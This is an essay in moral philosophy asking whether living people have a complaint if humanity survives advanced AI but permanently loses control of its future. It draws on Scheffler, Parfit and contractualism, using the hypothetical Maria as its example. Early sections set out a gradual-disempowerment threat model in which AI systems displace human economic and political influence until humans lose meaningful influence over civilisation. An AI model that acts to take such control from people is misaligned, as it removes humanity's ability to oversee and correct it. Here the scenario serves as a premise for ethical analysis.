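# Are people alive today wronged if humanity survives but loses its future?

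## What the complaint says and what it takes to make it out

Humanity could survive the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI), perhaps in comfort, and still permanently lose the power to determine its own future. Writers on AI risk call this permanent disempowerment. Most people who object to it do so on behalf of the generations who would live under it. Yet those later people might never have existed if events had gone differently, so it is hard to say that anyone made them worse off. This difficulty doesn't arise for people alive today. If what happens to later generations is part of how their own lives go, then whoever takes away humanity's future affects them too, and they can object on their own behalf.

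The posterity complaint is the objection that a person alive today can make to humanity losing its future, leaving aside any comfort, liberty or power she loses in her own lifetime. Much of the philosophy behind it is older than AI. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether events after a person's death can be bad for that person.

### Permanent disempowerment

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count surviving humans as permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way of regaining it. Heavy reliance on machines does not qualify, and neither does a temporary loss of control. People still have meaningful influence if they can use their institutions to challenge decisions and change the arrangements, even if they do not supervise every action or understand every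 piece of infrastructure. Extinction would also end human influence, but the posterity complaint concerns cases where humanity survives.

This could happen without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could happen slowly, through the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people tolerably well today, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and less obviously because the systems cannot run without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending equals about 70% of it, so to prosper a firm has to hire people and sell them things they want. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a similar reason to listen to them.

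Suppose that AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people. Firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that don't. Wages shrink, and households have less power to shape what the economy produces. The state begins to fund itself from taxes on AI profits and has less need of its citizens. Every step may look sensible to the people who take it, but companies that have grown rich on AI can spend money on policy and public opinion, which makes each of these changes harder to undo.

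Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humans unable to meet their basic needs, or extinct. They also describe a milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms, through shares, redistribution or a universal basic income, while nearly all economic activity comes to serve the AI systems' own operations. They count even this as an enormous loss of human potential. That claim needs more argument than they give it, because it is not obvious which people have lost anything if everyone is well fed and free to do as they like all day.

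The terms Bales (2024) uses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* help separate this case from worse ones. Domination occurs when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and incapacitation when people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It is a loss to the species and has little to do with democracy as such. A world under one human dictator is not disenfranchised in this sense, because a human still makes the decisions. Comfortable permanent disempowerment is disenfranchisement with little or no domination or incapacitation.

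Experts disagree widely about how likely we are to lose control of AI, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that control would be lost gradually, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues leave out the collective resistance and open conflict that gradual changes of this kind would probably provoke.

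### Complaints

In moral philosophy, a complaint is an objection that a particular person can make to an act because of what it does to her. She can have a complaint without voicing it or even knowing that she has it, and having one does not establish that anybody acted wrongly. If a doctor gives the last dose of a drug to the sicker of two patients, the other patient has a complaint, but the sicker patient's greater need justifies the doctor's choice.

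How broadly we define a complaint depends on what we count as an effect on a person. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, uses a narrow definition for simplicity, on which someone has a complaint if one of the available options would have left her with more well-being, and the complaint's strength depends on how much the choice affects her well-being. Other writers count more than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a rule that assigns burdens by race. The rule may burden a person no more than a lottery would, yet she can object to the rule and not to the lottery, because the rule shows contempt for her. A living person might likewise object to the loss of the future because it makes her life go worse, or because someone has treated her, and what she cares about, as if neither counted.

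Contractualism is the moral theory that gives complaints the largest role. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon's restatement of the theory in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) grounds those principles in what each individual has reason to want, or not to want, to happen in her own life. Whether a person can reasonably reject a principle depends on how her reasons compare with those of people in other positions. She may have to accept a burden if every alternative puts a heavier one on somebody else.

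Contractualists compare objections one person at a time. In a well-known case of Scanlon's, retold in Politika, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room during a World Cup match and is getting very painful electric shocks. The only way to spare him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes. A utilitarian, who adds up benefits and harms across people, must accept that, with enough viewers, the broadcast should continue. A contractualist compares Jones's pain with what each viewer would lose, a quarter of an hour of football, and stops the broadcast. The viewers cannot combine their losses into one large objection, because no viewer suffers the total. John Rawls accused utilitarians of ignoring this fact, which he called the separateness of persons.

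Refusing to add different people's complaints together causes problems. Suppose a lifeguard can reach either five stranded swimmers or one. Each of the six has the same objection to drowning, so a strict person-by-person comparison seems to end in a tie, which the lifeguard might as well settle by tossing a coin. Contractualists have proposed ways to avoid this result, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. The single sufferer has the strongest individual complaint, but few people would conclude that the million should suffer instead. So the method of complaints is not the whole of ethics, and Scanlon himself is frank about the difficulties of his theory. The method's strength is its requirement that an act be justifiable to each person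 it affects.

It also undermines the usual case for protecting the far future, which adds up the benefits to everyone who may one day live, so that even a tiny improvement in the odds is worth a great deal. Curran grants for the sake of argument that future people have ordinary complaints, but finds that each person's claim is still very weak, because nothing we can do now changes any one future person's prospects by much. A single patient who will otherwise die has a stronger claim than any of them. The same reasoning applies to the living. If each of the eight billion people alive today has only a faint posterity complaint, a contractualist cannot add those complaints together to make a strong one.

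### Why people born later may have no complaint

The search for complainants rests on a thought that many people find natural, that if something is bad, it must be bad for someone. The person-affecting view turns this thought into the principle that an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for some particular person or wrongs that person. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, tests strict versions of this view with a story in which everybody chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that makes them infertile, so human history ends when they die. If the choice was worse for nobody, the strict principles imply that nothing went badly and nobody did wrong. Parfit thought this deeply mistaken, though not obviously so.

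Disempowerment differs from that story because there are people afterwards who might have a complaint. The non-identity problem makes it hard to show that they do. Parfit illustrates the problem with two imaginary women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die at forty instead of eighty. If she refuses, she makes things much worse for that child. Clare has not yet conceived. If she conceives now, her child will die at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, who will live to eighty. The child she would have now will probably have a life well worth living, and the alternative for that child is never to exist. Most people think Clare should wait, but it is much harder to say whom she harms if she doesn't.

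The point about Clare's two months also applies to large events. Who is born depends on who meets whom and exactly when they conceive, and almost any big change in how people live affects both. Parfit's example is a cheap energy policy that causes lethal floods and heat waves centuries later. Its victims would not have existed under a cleaner policy.

Transferring important decisions to AI systems would likewise affect where people work, whom they marry and when they have children. If a healthy, content woman born under AI rule in 2120 protests that humanity should have kept control, someone can reply that if it had, she would never have been born, and that she seems glad she was. This reply fails against anyone born before the transfer, who would have existed either way.

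But a person can be wronged without being made worse off, and the last of the three ideas allows for this. Parfit's No Complainants Claim holds that an act can be wrong only if there is, or will at some time be, someone whom it wrongs. He thought some of the dead were among the clearest examples of people who are wronged but not made worse off. Pummer observes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that many people find this link between wrongness and complaints compelling. On this view, if you fail to do something people would have been grateful for, but nobody has a complaint, it is not clear what you did wrong. Parfit intended to return to the claim, but he died the morning after he submitted his draft on 1 January 2017, and the published essay does not discuss it further.

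Under the No Complainants Claim, one wronged person is enough, and she may belong to any generation. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) argues that ending humanity would wrong the forebears who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity. The posterity complaint belongs instead to people alive now. If it is valid, someone can accept the No Complainants Claim, think that nobody born after the change has a grievance, and still hold that disempowering humanity is wrong.

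### Maria

A hypothetical person, Maria, illustrates the argument. She is 50 in 2026, has a 15-year-old daughter, teaches at a school her grandparents helped to found, and will die in 2061. In version A, humanity permanently loses control of its future in 2045, and Maria knows this for the last sixteen years of her life. In version B, the loss happens in 2080, nineteen years after her death, when her daughter is 69. In version C, it happens in 2045, but those who know keep it from Maria, and she dies believing that people still decide where the world is going. In all three versions, everyone stays comfortable and free in daily life.

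These stipulations remove the ordinary grievances, but not quite every grievance about power. In A and C, Maria spends sixteen years among systems that could overrule her, and as Bales notes, some philosophers count the mere ability to control people as domination, whether or not anyone uses it. She also loses her small share in collective decisions. She could object to both even if she cared nothing for what came after her, so we have to set these objections aside before assessing her complaint about posterity. In version B neither objection arises, but Maria is no longer alive by 2080.

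A and C differ only in what she knows. If she had a complaint in A but none in C, it would be about her distress, or about how the news affected her remaining years, rather than about the loss of humanity's future itself. The people responsible could have avoided that complaint by lying to her more successfully, even though humanity would still have lost its future.

A complaint must also be an objection to what an act does to the person complaining. Maria may believe, perhaps rightly, that disempowerment is terrible for her grandchildren or that it is a sad end to the human story, but neither belief is yet a complaint of hers. She has to show that she herself loses something, and caring a great deal about others who might is not enough to show that.

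So the case depends on three questions, taken in order. The first is whether living people depend on humanity's future at all. Samuel Scheffler has argued that they do, and far more than they realise, but he imagines a world in which human beings die out, and in Maria's world they survive. The second question is therefore whether people depend only on others living after them, or also on those others being able to run their own affairs. The third is whether, if Maria does depend on later people running their own affairs, the loss of that future is a loss to her even when it comes after her death.

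Showing that someone was wronged takes more than showing that they lost something, since people also lose things to storms and bad luck. If humanity slides into disempowerment through many reasonable decisions, it may be unclear whom Maria can accuse. Even if she can accuse someone, her complaint must still survive the person-affecting objections, and it won't if its force depends on future people who have no complaint themselves. It must also be weighed against other people's complaints. The same AI systems that put the future at risk might cure diseases, and a patient who will die without the cure has a complaint against delay that is easy to state and very strong.

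## Showing that living people depend on humanity having a future

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, does not expect to survive his own death, but he expects other people to go on living after it. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) calls their continued life the collective afterlife and argues that we rely on it far more than we notice. *The Afterlife* consists of two lectures he gave at Berkeley and published in 2013 in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies by four other philosophers. When he writes about what "we" value, he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many there are.

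### The doomsday and infertility scenarios

Suppose you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks that most people in this doomsday scenario would feel deep dismay, even though they won't be there to see it happen, and that we can learn a good deal about our values from this reaction.

The dismay we would feel about the asteroid shows that we care about more than our own experiences. You might object that dismay is itself an unpleasant experience, so perhaps people only want to avoid feeling it. Scheffler answers that they wouldn't feel dismayed unless the event already mattered to them. We also care about more than getting the best consequences. Hardly anybody would respond by adding up all the joy and all the torture that the asteroid would end and checking which total was larger.

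We also want the things we value to last. According to Scheffler, you can believe that something is valuable without valuing it. If you value it, what happens to it can also bring you joy or grief, you think those feelings are warranted, and you see reasons to act for its sake. It would be hard to understand someone who valued a school in this way but didn't care at all whether it closed next week.

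The safest of these inferences is that we want the things we value to outlive us. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, points out that someone who thinks only experiences are good could still feel dismay, since the asteroid would prevent an enormous number of good ones. A person who cares only about consequences might assume, without calculating, that human life is good on balance. Neither point casts doubt on that desire.

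The news would also change what people do. Cancer researchers know that they may die long before anyone finds a cure, and they carry on anyway. Scheffler doubts that they would carry on if everybody else were about to die too. He grants that this is simply because nobody pursues a goal she knows she can't reach, but says we should be surprised by how many of our goals depend on what happens after we die.

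The asteroid also kills your children and your friends, and horror at that might explain most of the reaction. To separate that horror from the reaction to humanity ending, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. In this scenario nobody has to die early, and there are no particular future people to grieve for, because they will never exist. People in the novel still sink into apathy, even about sex, and the government opens porn shops to keep them interested in it. Scheffler doesn't insist on the details, but he finds the general picture plausible.

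Some activities would obviously lose their point. There would be no reason to develop safer buildings for people who will never live in them. A novelist could no longer hope to be read in a hundred years, and someone trying to keep up a tradition or ensure a nation's survival would be certain to fail. Scheffler also considers the more speculative possibility that music, good food and the pleasure of understanding things might lose their appeal. He suggests that our idea of a good life may assume that a life has a place in a long chain of generations. If so, we can't be sure what a good life would be for the last people in the chain.

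Scheffler's main assumption, which he calls the afterlife conjecture, is that people who faced the infertility scenario would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He finds this plausible but does not prove it. He stipulates that it is true and works out what would follow.

There are other possible explanations for the despair. People in the novel grew up expecting humanity to continue, so they may be suffering from shattered expectations. Scheffler finds it more likely that a generation that had always known it was the last would lack confidence from the start, though he supports this with little beyond his own sense of what is plausible. Another possible explanation is that the last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age. Scheffler replies that people would still regard the end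 of humanity as a catastrophe if well-programmed robots could care for them all. He may be right, but the novel gives him little support. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that James's characters hoard goods for their old age, and that the hoarding helps to wreck their society.

### What Maria could lose without knowing it

The afterlife conjecture concerns people who learn that humanity is ending. In version C of Maria's story, she never learns of humanity's fate. For now, suppose the threat is the one in Scheffler's own case, an asteroid due a month after she dies, and that people hide it from her. She teaches, plans and saves as before, and dies content. Whether the asteroid has affected her life depends on which of three theses we accept.

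According to the attitudinal dependency thesis, many things matter to us only as long as we are confident that humanity will continue. Maria never loses this confidence, so everything goes on mattering to her, and on this thesis alone she loses nothing because of the asteroid. According to the evaluative dependency thesis, the value of these things depends on whether humanity really does continue. According to the justificatory dependency thesis, we have good reason to attach importance to them only if it does. If either of the last two theses is true, the asteroid affects Maria even though she has never heard of it, because she is devoting her life to things that are worth less than she thinks, or that she has less reason to care about.

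Scheffler uses an imaginary drug to argue from the first thesis towards the other two. Suppose people have lost heart because humanity is about to end, and an all-powerful being offers to help them in one of two ways. It can restore humanity's future and their well-founded belief in it, or it can give them a drug that makes them falsely believe in that future. Either would bring back their enthusiasm. Scheffler expects we wouldn't regard the offers as equally good, because people who took the drug would attach importance to things that no longer deserved it. The people who deceive Maria have in effect given her the drug without asking her.

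As Scheffler acknowledges, this shows at most that we accept the evaluative and justificatory theses, and we might be wrong to accept them. He thinks it implausible that cancer research would be just as valuable with no future patients, or that efforts to keep a community alive would be just as valuable if it were doomed. He is less sure about intellectual work. If a historian lost all interest in his planned study of Bulgarian military history because humanity had no future, he might be making a mistake, or he might be discovering that the value of his work had always depended on its being part of an ongoing human history.

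The argument has another gap. People might refuse the drug simply because they want humanity to survive, whether or not its survival affects the value of their own activities. A father whose son is missing would rather have him back than take a pill that made him believe his son was home. It doesn't follow that he thinks his gardening is worthless without his son. So people's refusal of the drug can't show that the value of everything we do depends on posterity, and we have to consider activities one at a time.

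Scheffler himself lists several things that don't depend on humanity having a future. People in the infertile world would still want relief from severe pain. They would probably still value their friends, though friendships draw on shared interests, some of which would be gone. Getting a hotel onto your square in Monopoly matters only within the game, so the end of humanity can't make it matter any less. People might not feel like playing, though, since part of the pleasure of a game is the break it gives us from things that really count.

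The most important exception for a complainant is the collective afterlife itself, which Scheffler thinks matters to us even if we are not going to have it. People in the infertile world would still care intensely that nobody was coming after them. If posterity stopped mattering once it was lost, they would have no grounds to complain about losing it.

### Alvy Singer's homework

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. Yet if Scheffler is right that humanity's end in the near future would make many things matter less, it isn't clear why its end in the remote future shouldn't do the same.

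Scheffler takes it as a fact about us that our peace of mind requires humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after our deaths, but not forever. He admits that he can't quite explain why, but guesses that we don't know how to fit periods like billions of years into our everyday decision-making. That may explain why Alvy's doctor isn't worried, but it doesn't show that the doctor is right not to be.

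Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, turns Alvy's worry into an objection. Suppose people can live what Scheffler calls value-laden lives, full of things that matter to them, only if some of the people who come later do too. The last generation has no successors, so its members' lives are not value-laden. But then the lives of the generation before it are not value-laden either, and so on back to the first human beings. Since humanity will certainly end some day, it would follow that nobody has ever lived a value-laden life. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

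Scheffler's own claim is weaker. If a generation needs only successors of some sort, whatever their lives are like, then only the last generation fails, and the argument doesn't extend to earlier generations. Johnston thinks this is an odd place to stop, because he finds a future without value-laden lives at least as depressing as no future.

A better solution is to treat the dependence as partial. This also fits the afterlife conjecture, which concerns many of our activities but not all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation's lives contain 60 units of value of their own, plus 0.4 units for every unit of value in the next generation's lives. The last generation then has 60 units, the one before it has 84, the one before that has 93.6, and earlier generations get closer and closer to 100. On this view, the eventual end of the universe doesn't make anyone's life worthless,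 and whether it comes in a million years or a billion makes no noticeable difference to anyone living now.

On this picture, though, nearly all of what posterity contributes to a living person's life comes from the next few generations. Johnston similarly notes that our self-regarding reasons for wanting humanity to last might extend only a few generations past our deaths. This fits a complaint by Maria about losses in 2045 or 2080, which are very close to her in time. But it also means that the permanence of the loss adds less to her complaint than one might expect. If humanity lost its future for three hundred years and then recovered it, that would be nearly as bad for her as a permanent loss.

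### Whether people ought to lose heart

The critics mostly grant that the end of humanity would shake people badly, but they doubt that it should, at least for long. Susan Wolf, who replies to Scheffler in the book, expects people to be disoriented at first, but according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews she sees no good reason they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". In her view, they could still learn things, make beautiful things and look after one another, so Alvy would have reason to do his homework even if the world would end in about eighty years.

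Johnston puts similar weight on joy. The pleasure we take in food, music, conversation and other people's company is legitimate without future generations, and so is helping somebody who is in trouble now. He thinks this is enough to refute Scheffler. It counts against Scheffler's most sweeping claim, that the very idea of things mattering needs humanity to have a future if it is to keep a secure place in our thinking, but not against the afterlife conjecture, which allows that many things would still matter to us. Johnston also agrees that many of our long-term projects presuppose that humanity will continue.

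People in the infertility scenario might even change what they value rather than stop valuing things. They would give up their research on earthquakes and perhaps take up philosophy, which a person can enjoy for a lifetime without expecting to settle its questions. Their lives might be full and meaningful. But a person who replaces one thing she values with another may have lost something, even if the second is just as good.

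Scheffler's *One Life to Lead* (2025) helps to explain why. He defends what he calls an attachment-sensitive conception of a human life, on which we lead our lives largely through our attachments to particular people and projects. In the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel describes how Scheffler explains why our grief for someone we love fades over the years, although the person is still dead and the reason for grief seems as good as ever. On Scheffler's account, our reasons to get on with our own lives never went away, and they gradually regain their force. The last generation might likewise recover, as Wolf expects, and still have lost exactly what it mourned at first.

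Nothing in Nagel's account suggests that Scheffler has given up the argument of the lectures. Much of the new book, as Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* points out, attacks Derek Parfit's view that a pleasure or pain counts the same whenever in a life it comes. The passages on posterity quoted in Esoteric Revue's *One Life to Lead* (2025) continue Scheffler's earlier line of thought, describing people as members of a chain of generations who receive knowledge and values from their ancestors and hand them on. His 2025 handbook chapter, *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, also maintains that later generations matter greatly to us, for various reasons.

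The emphasis seems to have shifted from the despair people would feel at the end of humanity to their attachments to those who come later. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, had already proposed such a shift. He thinks that Scheffler relies too much on our contributing to humanity's future and that our attachment to that future gives a better reason to dread its loss. This extends the argument to people whose work does little for posterity but who still care about it.

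Timmerman gives the most detailed case against losing heart. He accepts that projects meant to benefit future people would lose value, but he doubts that other projects would. In his example, Alice, an artist, is carving a large ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests may not photograph it or discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still enjoy the sculpture exactly as much as she expected. If she now thinks it less worth finishing because the tradition of sculpture will die out, Timmerman thinks she is making a mistake, though he allows that reasonable people disagree.

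He seems right about Alice, and much of Maria's life is like the sculpture. Supper with her daughter is not worth any less because of what will happen in 2080. But the example has no bearing on things people do partly to hand something on, such as keeping open a school their grandparents helped found.

Timmerman also argues that people who do lose something need not be worse off overall. Suppose a young cancer researcher learns that humanity is ending, which makes her research worth less than she thought. She can fight global poverty instead, and perhaps save hundreds of lives. If her life then has at least as much value in total as she had expected, the end of humanity has not been bad for her overall. The last generation could also use up resources that it would otherwise have had to save. Timmerman compares these people to a family that has prepared for years to visit the Louvre, which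 burns down the night before. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the museum.

But the family could have gone cycling anyway, and the researcher could have worked on poverty. Timmerman answers that they wouldn't have, so the fire was still good for the family. A mugging can be good for someone in this sense if it leads her to take up boxing and she loves it, but most of us would still think she could complain about being mugged.

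Compensation also takes time and knowledge. Timmerman grants that people who learn the truth just before they die can't begin new projects. In version C, Maria never learns it, so she continues for years with work that has lost some of its point, and the people who deceive her also take away her chance to do something else. Timmerman's argument therefore works best in version A, where Maria has sixteen years to change course, and hardly works where the loss is hidden from her.

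Even someone who is fully compensated may have something to regret. Timmerman thinks it is reasonable to lament losing goods that you had good reason to expect and that are central to who you are. A woman who chose her job and her town because she wanted children has reason to mind that there will be none, even if she ends up just as happy. He borrows the philosopher Jeff McMahan's example of a young man whose fatal disease can be cured only by a treatment that erases his memories and transforms his character. The sixty good years that follow may be well worth having, but he may still be right to regret losing everything he was looking forward to. Such regret is self-regarding, but it doesn't show that he is worse off, so it can support a complaint only if complaints can be about more than well-being.

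### Whether posterity matters more to us than we do

Scheffler goes further than the three theses and concludes that, in at least one respect, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and no world leader has ever treated this as a crisis, but we would think it a catastrophe if there were going to be no new people.

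Hiller shows that this reasoning is fallacious. In the infertility scenario, the people now alive die and nobody comes after them. The combination is catastrophic, so we can't learn from the scenario which half is worse. Hiller imagines someone who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both fruits is worth 110 to her, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0, because she will die. If she loses the apples first, she loses 10, and when she then loses the oranges, she loses 100. This doesn't show that the oranges were worth ten times as much as the apples, because the figures might have been reversed if she had lost the oranges first. Hiller suspects that many people, if they could choose, would prefer that those now alive live on indefinitely rather than be replaced by new generations.

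Johnston also objects to this comparison. We can't care about anything unless certain conditions are in place, but that doesn't make the conditions matter more to us than the things we care about. Otherwise the Big Bang would matter more to us than our families. Scheffler anticipates this objection in his lectures, where he says that posterity differs from oxygen in two ways. It matters to us for its own sake, and losing it would seem to us a reason to care less about other things, whereas a lack of oxygen would merely stop us caring. These differences make posterity more than a background condition, but they don't show that it matters more to us than the things that depend on it.

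Maria's complaint doesn't depend on the ranking. She is mortal, so she is like the traveller who has already lost her apples, and the drop that matters to her is the one from 100 to 0. Hiller considers a similar reply and rejects it, because Scheffler wanted to uncover our deepest values, and if we would stop caring about posterity as soon as we could live forever, perhaps we never cared about it very deeply. That may be a fair objection given Scheffler's aims, but a traveller who has only oranges left can object to their theft without proving that she would have wanted them just as much if she still had apples.

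Scheffler presents our need for posterity as evidence that we are less egoistic than we suppose. Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher who replies in the book, also object that if I need posterity because my own life would fall apart without it, my concern for it is self-regarding after all. Johnston agrees with them. Scheffler answers that the word "egoism" doesn't matter much. The criticism helps the posterity complaint, since a complainant has to object to something that an act does to her.

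### Which thesis the complaint needs, and who can use it

If Maria relied only on the attitudinal thesis, she would have no complaint in version C. The posterity complaint needs the evaluative thesis, but only in the modest form that some of what Maria does is worth less if humanity has no future, whether or not she ever finds out. The justificatory thesis then follows. If she turned down better-paid work so that the school would be there for later children, and there will be no later children, her reason was weaker than she believed.

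The afterlife conjecture is evidence for this modest thesis, but a person's reaction doesn't settle whether the thesis is true of her. Alice might be mistaken to despair over her sculpture. A calm cancer researcher might feel nothing, even though her research would cure none of the patients she did it for.

It also doesn't matter very much if the conjecture is true only of some people, because complaints belong to individuals. Scheffler sets aside those who believe in a personal life after death, and Hiller objects that this leaves out a great many people whose attitudes might count against him. Michael Cholbi's *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (2015) argues that others may share the hope for posterity without sharing the rest of Scheffler's outlook. Someone who has spent thirty years restoring a woodland that will take two centuries to mature may have a serious complaint of this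 kind, even if a neighbour who lives for good company and good dinners has none.

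## Deciding what kind of future they depend on

Humanity ends in both of Scheffler's scenarios, but in Maria's world people still have babies after 2080, send them to school and tell them about their grandparents. To extend Scheffler's argument to her case, we have to work out which features of the future people were relying on.

### Human beings, persons, or people who share our values

Scheffler raises this question in the thirteenth footnote of his lectures. Suppose we knew that human beings were about to disappear, but that a new species of persons would suddenly emerge on earth, with minds enough like ours to reason and to value things. If this news restored our confidence in what we do, perhaps we need only persons of some kind, and if it didn't, perhaps we need human beings. Or perhaps we need people who share our values and will keep up our traditions, in which case the new species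 might do just as well as our own, and human beings without our values would be no help.

He doesn't settle on one answer. He thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values, but that we also want human beings to survive even though their values will change in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always like. Nonhuman persons might console us to some extent, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts that they would seem just as good as human successors, partly because they wouldn't give us what he calls a personalised relation to the future. This is the sense that if we could somehow come back, we would still have a place there, as if we had left a party early and the guests were still people we knew.

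Other philosophers think it matters less whether our successors are human. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, asks how far they could depart from humanity and still console us. She answers elsewhere that they needn't be human, but must recognise our existence and contributions and value similar things. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, likewise defines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings", who must live in conditions roughly equivalent to our own. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains that their lives needn't be exactly like ours, but they mustn't live in abject deprivation.

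In *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, Crocker (2021) holds that culture matters most, in a sense broad enough to include both Mozart and the quickest way to the toilets in a shopping centre. If aliens kidnapped the residents of Kathmandu or Calgary and raised their descendants in complete ignorance of life on earth, there might be many generations of these people, all biologically human. Crocker thinks we would still wish them well, and might feel some affection for them as members of our species, but that our other reasons for caring about posterity would no longer apply.

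These answers are about who our successors are, what they value and how well they live, and hardly at all about who makes the decisions. Danaher's phrase about equivalent conditions could perhaps cover this, since human beings run the world people live in now. But he explains the phrase in terms of shared values, aspirations and needs, all of which Maria's descendants could have.

### The four reasons and the condition of flourishing

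In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that our existing attachments give us strong reasons, apart from benevolence, to want the chain of generations not only to continue indefinitely but to do so in conditions conducive to human flourishing. This condition may not exclude disempowerment, although it seems to. In Bales's terms, Maria's descendants are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, so they can still build flourishing lives. Their world fails the condition only if flourishing includes having a say in where humanity is going, which is the point in dispute.

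The four kinds of reason in the book are more helpful here. Reasons of interest come from our own activities, many of which are worth more if later people will benefit from them or continue them. Reasons of love come from our attachment to humanity itself. Reasons of valuation come from our attachment to other things that would vanish if humanity did, such as beautiful singing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. Reasons of reciprocity come from the fact that later people depend on us for the world they inherit, while we depend on them for some of the value of what we do.

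Singing, celebrations and jokes would all survive a comfortable disempowerment, and might even do better if people had more leisure. Later generations could still benefit from most of what we hand down, so reciprocity would largely survive too. Maria has a stronger argument from love. Suppose she learned that a kind and competent guardian would make all her daughter's important decisions from age thirty until death. Maria would be dismayed, even if she were sure her daughter would be happy, because she wants more for her than comfort.

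Love of humanity may be similar. Crocker notes that Scheffler approvingly quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wanted the "great biological and spiritual adventure" of our species to continue. It would be much less of an adventure if someone else always decided where humanity went. In the Oxford lectures that became the book, Scheffler described our concern for humanity's future as a concern that human creativity should continue on its open-ended and unpredictable course. But the comparison with Maria's daughter makes disempowerment look worse than it is. A woman with a guardian can't run her own life, whereas the people of 2080 can and lack only a share in running the world.

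Reviewers of the book doubt that such reasons matter much. Greaves, in *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, finds it "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on what posterity does for the value of our own lives when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler denies that he means this, and says we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, make a milder criticism with an analogy. Rich people may have their own reasons to want global poverty to end, but those reasons are trivial compared with how bad poverty is for the poor.

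Both criticisms are weaker against the posterity complaint. In a comfortable disempowerment nobody is poor or miserable, so there is much less suffering to make Maria's reasons look trivial. Meijers and Wolters also support her case when they suggest that, if justice requires us to protect people's capacity to live by their own conception of a good life, and that capacity depends on later generations flourishing, we may owe it to our contemporaries to look after posterity.

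### Running the infertility test again

Suppose people learn today that humanity will permanently lose control of its future in 2080, and that everyone born afterwards will be healthy, comfortable and free in daily life. Most people would suspect that the comfort wouldn't last, since nobody would then be able to insist on it. That fear is reasonable, but it is about their descendants' welfare. To isolate the loss of control, as the infertility scenario isolated the loss of posterity, we have to suppose that the comfort is guaranteed.

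With the guarantee in place, it is hard to imagine anything like the apathy in P. D. James's novel, because people would still be bringing up children who had good lives ahead of them. The novel offers little guidance, because its characters have lost their say in government as well as the prospect of descendants. An authoritarian regime in Britain has won popular support by promising freedom from fear, want and boredom. Readers can't tell how gloomy these people would have been under the same regime if they had had grandchildren.

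It is easier to predict what would happen to the particular activities that Scheffler thinks human extinction would threaten, such as projects with distant goals, work for future audiences, traditions, and efforts to help a nation or community survive.

Medical research, his main example of a project with a distant goal, is almost unaffected, because there are still patients to help after 2080. A researcher may find that AI systems do her job better than she can, but that could happen just as easily if people stayed in charge. The projects that fail are those with self-government as part of their goal. Scheffler's list of long-term projects includes political activism and the reform of institutions. If someone spends her life trying to give ordinary people more say over how their country is run, permanent disempowerment makes her goal impossible.

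A novelist in a disempowered world would still have an audience, and her readers may have more time for her books. Writers who want to help people decide something would be worse off. Scheffler wonders whether a political philosopher would go on writing about liberty and equality if humanity were dying out. In a disempowered world, people could read her articles and agree with them, but they would have no power to act on them. The New Statesman (2020) mentions that the activities Scheffler thinks depend on posterity include those that help us imagine possibilities for human society. People might still enjoy a utopian novel if nobody could ever build a utopia, but it would have lost part of its purpose.

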